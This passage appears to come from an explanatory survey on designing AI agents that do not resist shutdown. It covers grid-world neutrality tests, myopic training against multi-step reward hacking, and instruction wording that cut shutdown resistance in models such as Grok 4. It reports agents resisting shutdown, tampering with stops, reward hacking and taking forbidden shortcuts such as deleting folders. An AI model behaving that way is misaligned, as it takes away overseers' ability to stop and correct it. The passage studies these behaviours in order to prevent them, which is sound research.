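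In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way. Thorstad describes their tests, in which an agent moved around a grid, collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They measured how evenly the agent chose between possible game lengths l:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l).

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, while one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. A second measure, usefulness, is the number of coins the agent collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

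Thorstad objects that an agent can get full marks under this definition of usefulness and still lose a lot. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and lets the agent collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet both get full marks. The loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. A storage manager that chose at random between 30 days and a year would average 1,975 GB instead of 3,650 GB. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

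A defender of making the agent neutral about how long it runs can argue that the operator should decide that instead. If the operator always does, the storage manager loses nothing by being neutral. This argument is weaker when good work also keeps the agent running. A neutral storage manager would have no preference between preventing a server crash and letting it end the run, even though the operator would want the crash prevented.

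Random choice also leaves some risk of tampering. In the grid world, a perfectly neutral agent still extends half of its games when doing so leaves it no worse off. An operator must therefore ensure that interfering with a stop always leaves the agent worse off.

### Changing the training or the instructions

Developers change a language model's training or instructions and test whether its behaviour changes, because the trained model has no utility function that they can edit directly.

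One possible change is to stop rewarding an agent's early steps for their distant results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes *myopic* training, in which outcomes beyond a limited time don't affect how the agent is adjusted. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues combined it with feedback on whether an overseer approved of the agent's actions, and found that this could prevent multi-step reward hacks in language-model agents. One of their examples involved test-driven development, in which a programmer writes tests before the code that has to pass them.

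Suppose the storage manager requests a second disk at step 1 and finishes its job at step 20. Ordinary training makes such requests more common if they tend to lead to finished jobs. Under myopic training with a one-step limit, the later success does not reinforce the request, so the agent learns to make it only if the overseer approves. The agent can still learn useful long plans if the overseer recognises their first steps as good.

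This method does not prevent a hack that is rewarded immediately. Deleting a folder frees space at once, so training would reinforce deletion unless the score or the overseer penalised it. Training would also reinforce a harmful step if the overseer mistook it for a sensible one.

Training against a particular failure may not carry over to similar ones, as GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results on OpenAI's clean-up test suggest.

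Instructions are easier to change than training. In the small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, clearer rules and a way to report a blocked job both sharply reduced forbidden shortcuts. Thorstad reports that in the maths test with a shutdown script, Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when models were told that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Chin reports a much higher rate for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions, so the effect of the exact wording is uncertain.

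In separate tests on three models, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated resistance by explaining that to comply, the model should keep requesting the next problem. Explaining that a more capable system would replace the model also eliminated it. An operator could tell the storage manager which command ends the job and why the job may be stopped early. The software should also reload these instructions whenever the agent summarizes its memory, since the summary may omit them.
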